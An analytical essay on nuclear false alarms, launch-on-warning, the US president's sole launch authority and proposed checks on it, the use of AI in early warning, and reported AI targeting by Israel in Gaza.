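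Officials have judged the same warning times differently. McNamara assured a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes was enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, and launch. About a year earlier, a study for the National Security Council had found that 15 minutes was hardly enough. A critic inside the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but thought that policy shouldn't require him to.

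### NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed some 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Staff had been testing the computers with software designed to simulate an attack realistically, and the simulation had somehow got into the live display. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning was hard to dismiss as a local fault because it also appeared at other command posts.

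The screen showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. According to Brown's memo, officers at SAC and the Pentagon spotted anomalies within sixty seconds, and NORAD's own staff did so in about a minute. Officers declared the warning false in under six minutes because the sensor data contradicted it. By the end of the incident, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president on board.

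According to the records that the National Security Archive summarises, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's version. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had done so. Although Brown was defending a system his own department ran, he was writing a top-secret memo to the president, who could have checked it, so his account of what the forces did is probably more reliable.

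NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but could not get the money. After the alarm, the government paid $16 million for an off-site test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### NORAD, June 1980

At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, where nobody had seen a launch. Two minutes after the first reading, the SAC duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2.37, a Pentagon screen began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles.

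Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, uses declassified records to reconstruct how the alarm continued after NORAD gave an all-clear at 2.28. The Pentagon's duty officer opened a missile display conference at 2.39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference at 2.49, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off as a result. The conference closed at 2.57, 32 minutes after the first false reading, by which time a real land-based missile would have landed.

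Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that the duty officer raised the alert to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, since the officer could have ended the incident much earlier. Podvig thinks people kept working through their checklists, none of which covered what to do when nobody trusted the machine.

A 46-cent chip caused the false warnings. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending. Three days later, they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings came back. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the duty officers' conference ended.

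Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machine. GAO witnesses told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements are compatible, because starting bomber engines in response to a faulty chip is a reaction, but one that falls far short of launching missiles.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, is more worried in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the alarms were symptoms of a badly designed command system, and that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals instead of learning from the alarms. He also asks what officers would have done if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data. Such a coincidence was plausible, since eleven weeks before the June alarm the Soviet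 Union had fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them briefly seemed to be heading for the United States.

The best-known story from this period is hard to date. Gates wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball to June 1980. The number 2,200 seems to come from the chip that wrote twos, which would fit June, but Gates blamed an exercise tape, which fits November. Whichever date is right, Brzezinski's wish to confirm the report before waking Carter was a check, and it used up time that the president would have needed.

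### Petrov, September 1983

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a US intelligence board later concluded that Washington may unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger" that year.

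Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the satellite warning of five missiles was a false alarm. In interviews years later, he recalled deciding in about five minutes. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, he did not trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. The usual explanation for the false readings is sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

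Only some of this was strong evidence. After five minutes the missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon, so the lack of a radar detection meant little. Petrov's argument from numbers assumed that an American attack would be massive, but a first strike on the Soviet leadership might have been small. He was right, but perhaps partly by luck. His job was to report, and others would have had to decide on a launch, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a war goes beyond the evidence. No published Soviet record is as detailed as the American ones.

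### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

The alarm of 25 January 1995 was different because the radar was working correctly. Russian operators saw a large rocket rise from the Norwegian coast on a path that resembled that of a missile fired from a US submarine. It was a research rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

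The alert reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for consulting his commanders, for the first time. The operators kept tracking the rocket and within several minutes could see that it would land far from Russia. Historians still disagree about how seriously Yeltsin and his generals took the alert. The crews needed the foreign ministry's notice of the launch, because a second sensor of the same kind would only have detected the same rocket.

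### How much four cases can prove

In all four cases somebody doubted the warning in time, but this may not mean that people are a reliable safeguard. Brown concluded that they were, telling Carter that the 1979 alarm was on the whole reassuring.

Four successes are weak evidence that people reliably reject serious false alarms. If people wrongly accepted half of them, they would still get through four in a row about 6 percent of the time. By the usual statistical standard, four successes rule out only failure rates above about 53 percent. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 detections between January 1979 and June 1980 that might have threatened North America, and none led to a launch. Counting all of these as successes would rule out failure rates above about 2 percent, but most were routine and did not test anyone's judgement as the June alarm did.

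Survivorship bias makes the record look even better. If one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it, so people who study past alarms will mostly find ones that ended well, whether because the system was safe or by luck. Secrecy and missing records also distort the sample. NORAD kept no record of random equipment faults before June 1980, and a brief false alarm on 28 May of that year, when one screen showed 9,000 missiles, was not made public for more than three decades.

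The cases are more useful for showing how people caught the errors. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared a processed display with the raw sensor data. Petrov relied mainly on background knowledge. None of the four cases shows what officers would have done if the second sensor's data had matched the first's.

### What a second sensor is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on that second sensor. Let p be the chance that an attack begins in a given period, d the chance that a sensor detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm when there is none. After one alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

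pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

As an invented example, suppose that in any ten-minute period the chance of an attack (p) is 1 in 10 million, the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack (f) is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that the sensor detects an attack when there is one (d) is 99 percent. That amounts to about a half percent chance of attack a year and one false alarm about every two years. In 10 billion periods there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 990, and about 100,000 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm signals a real attack is therefore 990 in 100,990, or about 1 percent. The alarm is almost certainly false, even though the sensor is right 99.999 percent of the time when there is no attack, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

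A second sensor that is just as good and fails for unrelated reasons would confirm about 980 of the 990 detected attacks but only one of the 100,000 false alarms. When both sensors raise the alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 99.9 percent.

That confidence depends almost entirely on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. If the second sensor repeats just 1 percent of the first one's false alarms, it confirms about 1,000 false alarms and 980 real attacks, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is a real attack falls to about 50 percent.

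| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance of a real attack when both raise the alarm |
|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

The US system combines satellites, which detect heat, with radars, which detect solid objects, because the same fault is unlikely to fool both. In 1980, however, the command posts' screens all depended on NORAD's one faulty message system, so three screens showing missiles were little stronger evidence of an attack than one. If the second sensor detects nothing when it should have detected something, the chance of an attack drops to about 1 in 10,000. The officers were in roughly this position.

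The international situation matters just as much. The same faulty chip would have been far more dangerous in a severe crisis, when p might be 1 in 10,000. One alarm would then mean a 91 percent chance of attack, and the chance would still be about 9 percent if the second sensor gave no alarm.

### Keeping or dropping the option

Supporters of launch on warning argue that it makes an attack less likely. Harold Brown wrote in 1970 that it could make a strike on US silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, because the attacker might hit empty holes. The Reagan administration decided not to rely on it but wanted Soviet planners to remain unsure. Chambers and colleagues largely agree and add that a leader considering an attack can't be confident of controlling what follows if he knows the US president has minutes to decide and hundreds of missiles at hand.

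They consider a mistaken mass launch extremely unlikely. Officers identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision, and the government has added safeguards since. They therefore advise keeping the option to launch on warning, and recommend preparing advisers better, getting better early signs of an attack, and making forces and communications more likely to survive one.

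Odom, who had taken some of the telephone calls, argued in 1979 for removing launch on warning from the war plan. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" and questioned what a launch would achieve, since the US missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos that had already fired. Paul Nitze, a longtime official with hawkish views, thought launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president both worried about keeping weapons on such high alert, but neither changed the posture.

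Chambers and colleagues provide some of the best evidence against their own conclusion. They accept that Russia almost certainly couldn't destroy the US submarines at sea, so a president who rode out an attack could still retaliate massively. They also think there would be little pressure to launch early unless an enemy attempted a huge disarming strike, which they call extremely unlikely. The option to launch early therefore adds deterrence mainly against such a strike, which the submarines already do a great deal to deter.

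Whether launch on warning is worth keeping depends on how much it reduces the chance of a first strike and how likely it makes a mistaken launch. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of a Russian first strike from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. If a mistaken launch would be about as catastrophic, the option is worth keeping only if the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, but governments could at least try to compare them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* faults a Pentagon review of nuclear policy for asserting the danger of a surprise attack without weighing it against that of a mistaken launch.

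The false alarms happened and should be taken seriously, but they don't show that launch on warning has no deterrent effect, because any attacks it deterred would have left no trace. A government could also keep the ability to launch quickly while planning and training to ride out an attack. An enemy could never be sure that the government would wait, so much of the deterrence would remain.

### AI in early warning

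The US military is already linking its nuclear command systems to networks that use AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command systems relies on AI to make sense of incoming data, and that integrating nuclear command and communications is one of the strategy's five lines of effort. This integration does not mean that an AI system decides whether an attack is under way, and the major nuclear powers broadly agree that people must decide on nuclear use.

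The argument for AI in early warning is that it could read sensor data faster and with fewer errors, leaving the president more time to decide. The main opportunity to save time is in the six to eight minutes of assessment, because AI can't slow a missile down and can do little about the seven minutes needed to send the order and launch. If software cut assessment to one minute, the president would gain five to seven minutes, roughly doubling the time in Gates's estimate. Software that spotted an enemy's preparations before launch could add hours, though such signs are more ambiguous than a missile in flight.

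Amoroso and colleagues call this gain an illusion. Even a system with an excellent average record can make a rare mistake, and one mistake here could be catastrophic, so people would have to check its warnings. AI systems can also fail on inputs that would not confuse a person, and their opacity makes their warnings slower to check. Checking could then take at least as much time as the software saved.

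The objection is sound but doesn't show that the net gain would be zero. Officers already check warnings, so AI adds checking time only if its output is harder to check than the old displays were. That depends on the program's design. Officers can't quickly check a warning that reads only "attack, 97 percent," but they may be able to if the program also highlights the satellite image behind it.

Testing is a harder problem. To be 95 percent confident that a warning system gives fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 ten-minute periods, engineers would have to run it for about 300,000 periods without a false alarm, which takes nearly six years. They would arguably have to start over after any major update. Since there has never been a real mass missile attack, they would also have to train and test the system's ability to detect an attack on simulations like the one that caused the 1979 alarm.

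AI could also make errors more correlated. If one model combined the satellite and radar data and sent its assessment to every command post, officers at four posts would agree because they were all reading the same output. This would move the system down the rows of the table above, and a second confirmation could add almost no evidence. Separate models could have a similar problem if engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

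People may also trust a polished assessment too readily. In June 1980, numbers that made no sense and screens that disagreed were two of the three reasons for doubt. An AI system that smoothed over such inconsistencies would hide those clues. Podvig imagines an AI-generated assessment in place of the crude numbers and warns that a call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the software had produced it. Still, SAC's crews started their engines because of a very simple display, and Podvig doubts that the sophistication of the technology matters as much as the procedures around it and the assumptions behind those procedures.

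Automation can also help with checking. After 1980, NORAD added software that traced each outgoing message back to its source and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. SAC required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews. An AI system could make that comparison in seconds and flag any disagreement.

AI's effect on the handling of false alarms depends largely on whether it replaces the separate satellite and radar feeds or supplements them. If officers see only a combined assessment, they lose the comparison that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If they keep the raw data, they can still compare the feeds, but they will have one more assessment to reconcile in the same few minutes.

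## The debate over who may order a nuclear launch

Officers judge whether a warning is real, but only the US president can order a nuclear launch, and the order doesn't require anyone else's consent. This power is called sole authority. The defense secretary and the generals can advise and object, but neither they nor Congress has a vote. *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists (Knight-Boyle, 2025), cites a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said they were somewhat or very uncomfortable with this.

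Sole authority to order a nuclear launch is older than nuclear missiles. People usually defend it by pointing out that a missile takes only half an hour to arrive, but it began for a different reason.

### Why one person holds the power

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the head of the atomic bomb project reported that a third bomb would soon be ready. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Harry Truman, who had played little part in ordering the first two strikes, told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

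In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman refused to give the military custody of atomic bombs. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks at the time, so whoever held one could use it. That September, the National Security Council put the president's control in writing.

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch began as Truman's check on the armed forces, at a time when US bombers needed about six weeks to get ready for war. The argument that sole authority is needed for speed came later. Adding a second civilian to the decision would fit Truman's purpose quite well, but giving generals a veto would not.

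### Pre-delegation and its end

Time pressure at first led presidents to delegate some of this power. In the 1950s the United States had little early warning and no dependable way to get an order from the president to the forces, and a surprise attack might have killed him. Dwight Eisenhower turned to pre-delegation, adopting a policy in March 1956 that allowed for authorization "given in advance" (quoted in Wellerstein 2020, *NSC 5602/1, “Basic National Security Policy”*). A month later he let air defence units fire nuclear weapons at bombers attacking US territory.

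President Eisenhower approved broader guidelines in May 1957, which Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive, has published in full. He approved detailed instructions for senior commanders in 1959. The commanders could use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they had no time or no means to reach the president. The public had no documentary proof of this until the Archive published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* in 1998.

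The instructions contained some safeguards. One passage in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers the case where a nuclear attack on the United States has "in fact occurred", officers have authenticated it by procedures the president approved, and it has cut off contact with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Censors have removed the description of what the commander could then do. The parallel order, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told that commander to warn his manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets. So for this case at least, Eisenhower's officers had to wait for an actual attack and could still recall the bombers, two protections that launch on warning removes.

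In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might start "the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in place. Standing orders code-named Furtherance called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968 all the advisers who met Lyndon Johnson about these orders urged him to revise them. He did, and the new orders required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons only.

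The last formal pre-delegation seems to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, who oversaw US nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made the practice less necessary. Pre-delegation is one of the clearest cases on record of time pressure weakening a check on the use of force, though governments later restored the check.

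### How an order reaches the crews

Most of the legal review happens years before a launch. Military planners prepare strike options, lawyers check them against the law of war, and the options go into a book that an officer carries near the president in a briefcase known as the football. Inkstick's *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use but Need More* notes that the lawyers' approval is conditional. An option that is legal as a response to one kind of Russian attack may be illegal as a response to another, so someone still has to judge whether it is legal in the circumstances.

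In a crisis, the president would talk to advisers on a secure line. If he wanted to discuss strike options, the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre would convene a nuclear decision conference, and the head of Strategic Command would probably brief him. He could choose an option from the book, ask for a new one or wait. New options also go through legal review, though a faster one, but planners could not build a large new option in time to answer an incoming attack.

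To order a launch, the president proves his identity by reading out a code from a card called the biscuit. The command centre then turns his order into an encrypted message, which it can send within about a minute. The message is about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews open a safe, compare the message with a sealed card and, if the codes match, prepare to fire. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen.

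The two-person rule bars anyone from acting alone on a critical step with a nuclear weapon. It applies to everyone in the chain of command except the president. Like the codes, it protects against a forged order or a rogue officer, but it is no check on whether the president understood the warning, had a good reason for the order or was sober.

The launch crews are also a weak check. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing, the squadron would still launch about 81 percent of the time. Because only two crews are needed, neither an enemy who kills a few crews nor a few dissenters can prevent a launch.

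### Where an officer could refuse

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force told him he had no need to know, removed him from training and eventually discharged him.

His question was reasonable, but a launch crew is badly placed to answer it. Military law requires officers to obey legal orders and refuse illegal ones. But a crew in a bunker sees only a short coded message, with no explanation, and has to assume its superiors have checked the order. Refusing a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty. The senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command are the ones who might know enough to object.

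In November 2017 senators asked what those officers would do. The hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), was the first on the subject by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. Kehler testified that he would have refused an illegal order. If an order had skipped the usual consultation, he would have said he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler admitted he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy official, suggested that the president could have the defense secretary repeat the order, then replace either the secretary or the commander. A commander's objection would therefore delay a launch, but a determined president could probably overcome it.

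Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told the senators to distinguish between a president responding to a reported attack and one ordering a strike unprompted. In the first case, the president has minutes to decide, and Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever the president ordered. In the second, the president needs the cooperation of many people, who would ask why. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal.

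Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he worried less about a president who went mad in peacetime than about one who was erratic in wartime, when officers would have reason to expect a nuclear order and the order would be easier to justify legally. Weaver argued that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if the president could show that it would save 170 million Americans.

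Officials have twice tried to add a check themselves. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to bring any nuclear order from Nixon to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the launch system to call him if Donald Trump gave a nuclear order. Milley also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack.

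Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. He was entitled to join a decision conference, so asking officers to include him was fairly close to asking them to follow procedure. But he could not block an order, and neither man's instruction would have worked unless the officer who took the president's call chose to follow it.

### Proposals for a second voice

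Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, object to relying on this kind of improvisation. Obeying a reckless order could be catastrophic, but officers who disobey one without clear legal backing damage civilian control of the military. Betts and Waxman want a rule that tells officers in advance when an order is incomplete. The table compares their plan with the main alternatives, and its times are rough estimates.

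| Proposal | Decisions it covers | Who must agree | Time needed in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | First use, except under enemy attack | Defense secretary and attorney general | Minutes for a signature, hours for a serious legal opinion |
| Second official's consent | First use or every launch, depending on the version | One other senior official | Minutes, if the official is well informed |
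| Markey-Lieu bill | First use | Congress | At least a day |
| No first use | First use | Nobody, because the option is gone | None |

Under Betts and Waxman's plan, the defense secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy. The first certification would mostly repeat the proof of identity that the biscuit provides, though it would add some protection against hackers or a stolen code. Only the second involves examining the president's reasons. An officer who received an order without it would have firm legal grounds for refusing.

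The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so if one refused to sign, he could look for a deputy who would. The attorney general could also approve a whole class of strikes at the start of a war, making each later certificate a formality. Representative Scott Peters introduced a related bill in 2025 that would require the defense secretary to certify a first strike to Congress, which would at least inform someone outside the president's administration.

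Betts and Waxman's plan protects against a rash president, but its exception for enemy attack leaves a larger gap, since the plan offers almost no protection against a false alarm from a faulty sensor. Officers' screens would show an attack, so the president would invoke the exception and the certificates would no longer be needed.

At the 2017 hearing, Senator Tom Udall asked whether someone such as the vice president should have to agree to a first strike. Knight-Boyle objects to requiring a second person's consent in general, because that person might be dead or out of reach when needed. A list of substitutes would largely solve that problem for a first strike. If each of three officials has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three are unreachable is one in a thousand. An attack on Washington could make all three unreachable at once, which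 is a good reason not to require their consent for retaliation.

It is harder to ensure that whoever must consent to a launch is independent of the president. A defense secretary who refuses can lose his job within the hour. The vice president is a better choice because she is elected and the president can't fire her, but she would probably rely on the same briefing as the president. If she had only five minutes and one set of slides, her consent would add little to the president's own judgment.

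In January 2025, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced their bill to bar a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised nuclear use. Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when hardly anyone disagreed. A vote on using nuclear weapons first would probably take longer, and it could alert the enemy, who might attack before the vote was over.

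A broad authorisation early in a war could turn this check into a formality. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that the bill was a good step, but that a president might make an ill-conceived nuclear decision years into a conflict. Congress might have given its permission long before then. It could reduce this risk by making the authorisation expire after a few weeks or by naming the targets it covered.

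Bills now before Congress would make it US policy never to use nuclear weapons first. The policy would add no delay in a crisis because the government would already have made the decision. But a declaration alone would leave the codes and the launch procedure unchanged. A president could reverse or ignore it, and the crews would receive the same 150-character launch order. The policy would work better if planners also removed first strikes from the book of prepared strike options, so that a president who wanted one had to ask for it and wait for lawyers to review it.

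All four proposals concentrate on first use, and for good reason. A president considering a first strike usually faces no incoming missile, so the pressure to hurry is mostly induced, and taking an extra hour to consult the attorney general would seldom affect the outcome. With launch on warning, the pressure is inherent, and an hour's delay would amount to deciding to ride out the attack.

Some cases fall in between. McKeon gave the example of an enemy that has several missiles on their launch pads and, according to good intelligence, means to fire them at the United States. Striking first might then be lawful self-defence, and there might be little time, but misreading the intelligence would start a nuclear war. A short certification, perhaps limited to one hour, would be worth some military risk. Any rule would still have to specify who decides that an attack is imminent. If the president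 alone decides, he can use the exception to avoid the check.

### The case for sole authority

In the Texas National Security Review's *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, political scientist Rachel Whitlark opposes new limits. Her argument rests on the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president needs them and never go off by accident or without authority, but measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. If an enemy thought Congress might delay a launch, it might be less sure that the weapons would always work and more willing to attack. US allies might share that doubt and build their own nuclear weapons.

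This is a strong argument against slowing down retaliation, which most of these proposals exempt, but a weaker one against slowing down first use. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and all three witnesses in 2017 thought this ambiguity helped deter enemies. Requiring a second signature would leave the ambiguity in place, since an enemy could not count on the attorney general to refuse. A no-first-use policy would reduce it much more. But Joe Biden, then vice president, said in January 2017 that it was hard to imagine a plausible case in which the United States would need to use nuclear weapons first.

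Defenders of the present system also appeal to civilian control. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* counts keeping the launch decision out of the military's hands as one of the system's virtues. Certification would also keep the decision in civilian hands, because the defense secretary and the attorney general are civilians. It would arguably do so more securely than the current system, since the only people now in a position to stop a reckless order are generals.

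The constitutional objection is harder to answer. Because the president is commander in chief, courts might strike down a law that gave his own appointees a veto. But McKeon thought Congress's power to declare war already made its approval necessary for a US first strike on a nuclear-armed state. The courts have mostly avoided such disputes. A president could adopt certification by executive order without raising the constitutional question, but the next president could cancel the order.

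Whitlark doubts that any president could get Congress to authorise a nuclear launch in the current partisan climate, even with unlimited time. She sees this as a danger because enemies could exploit it. It could equally count in the bill's favour if most of the strikes Congress refused were bad ideas.

She thinks the present system has flaws. She writes that inexperienced leaders may lean towards launching because the government designed the system for launch on warning. She would train presidents on realistic scenarios and have defence and legal officials discuss these scenarios with Congress in peacetime. Both ideas are sensible and would add no delay in a crisis, but neither would let anyone refuse an order.

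Knight-Boyle also finds serious drawbacks in every reform and concludes that sole authority may be the best available system while nuclear weapons exist. That seems too pessimistic about first use. Certification has flaws, but the existing safeguard is a general who says he has a question, and a law would strengthen his position.

### Other nuclear states

Nuclear states divide the power to order a launch in different ways. According to War on the Rocks, almost all of them claim to have some version of a two-person rule, and many give a role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff. The details are often unclear. In Russia, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases like the president's, but outsiders don't know whether either man can veto a launch or merely passes on the order.

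Britain also leaves the decision to one person, the prime minister, but under less time pressure. All British nuclear weapons are on submarines, and at least one submarine is always hidden at sea, so the prime minister never has to fire quickly to save them. Each new prime minister writes letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This resembles Eisenhower's pre-delegation, except that the prime minister can also tell the commander not to retaliate. The prime minister has days to think about the instructions but can't know the circumstances in which a commander will open the letter.

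The Soviet Union went further towards automation in the 1980s by building Perimeter, a system to pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, sensors would detect nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command, but a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised not to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The US defence law for 2025, passed a month later, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people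 must act to carry out the president's decision. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. More than a hundred states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

The 2022 statement covers the information that leads to a decision, so it should apply to the assessment of a missile warning. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision itself, so a country could let software detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and still comply as long as a person gave the order. The pledges do not provide for inspections, and it is hard to see how an outsider could check what software a command centre runs.

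None of these commitments sets a minimum time for the decision or says what the person must be able to see. Suppose an AI system reports an attack and highlights one option, and the president has five minutes to decide. If he approves that option after twenty seconds, a human has made the decision and the government has kept its commitment. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders may defer more readily to systems that seem to reason as people do but only imitate reasoning. Sole authority adds to the danger because no second person has to agree.

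In 1962 the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they intended to consult them before using nuclear weapons, "if time permits". The pledges on human control contain no such phrase, but a missile's flight time could limit them in much the same way. A stronger pledge would commit the government to preserving the separate sensor data that exposed the earlier false alarms. It could also rule out launching until a warhead had landed, which would give the president more than a few minutes to decide.

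## What AI targeting in Gaza and Iran shows

Armed forces already use AI to recommend conventional targets, so evidence about human approval can now come from actual wars as well as from theory and old nuclear alarms. Two of the main cases are Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The evidence from both is patchy. Officials have described their rules, a few documents have surfaced, and Israeli officers have anonymously told journalists what they did, but neither government has published records of how long its staff reviewed each target or how many targets they rejected.

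### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other physical targets, while Lavender deals with people. Israel's armed forces, the IDF (2024), acknowledge both systems in a statement last updated in October 2026. They say Gospel, first used in an operation in 2021, combines large data sets and suggests which objects an analyst should examine. They describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about suspected militants.

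Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender as a machine-learning program that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Its account draws on media reports and a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army first used in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

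The tool used positive-unlabelled learning. The program starts with people the army already suspects, finds what their data have in common, and looks for similar people in the rest of the population. Warning signs might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or changing phones often. Because nobody has labelled the rest of the population, the program has no confirmed civilians to learn from and can mistake a militant's brother for a militant. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

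### The 20-second check

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, quotes six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the investigation for Fortune but notes that the magazine could not verify the officers’ accounts.

According to the officers, the army changed its targeting policy before it relied on the software. In earlier wars it had bombed only senior militants in their homes, and officers built the case against each one by hand. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it made members of Hamas's military wing of any rank targets. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, and the army turned to Lavender to fill it. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred randomly chosen names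 from Lavender and found that 90 percent had ties to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the raw intelligence.

The 20-second figure comes from one of the six, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. He spent that time confirming that the target was a man, for instance from the target's voice, and said he had "zero added value as a human". Someone still had to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill, so the full review involved more than those 20 seconds.

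B. also said that he did dozens of these checks a day. Fifty would have taken him 17 minutes. He surely had other work, but this suggests that the checks were short because his superiors asked for nothing more, not because he lacked time. Lavender made it possible to attack far more people, but commanders decided how little scrutiny each of them would get. Another officer defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time.

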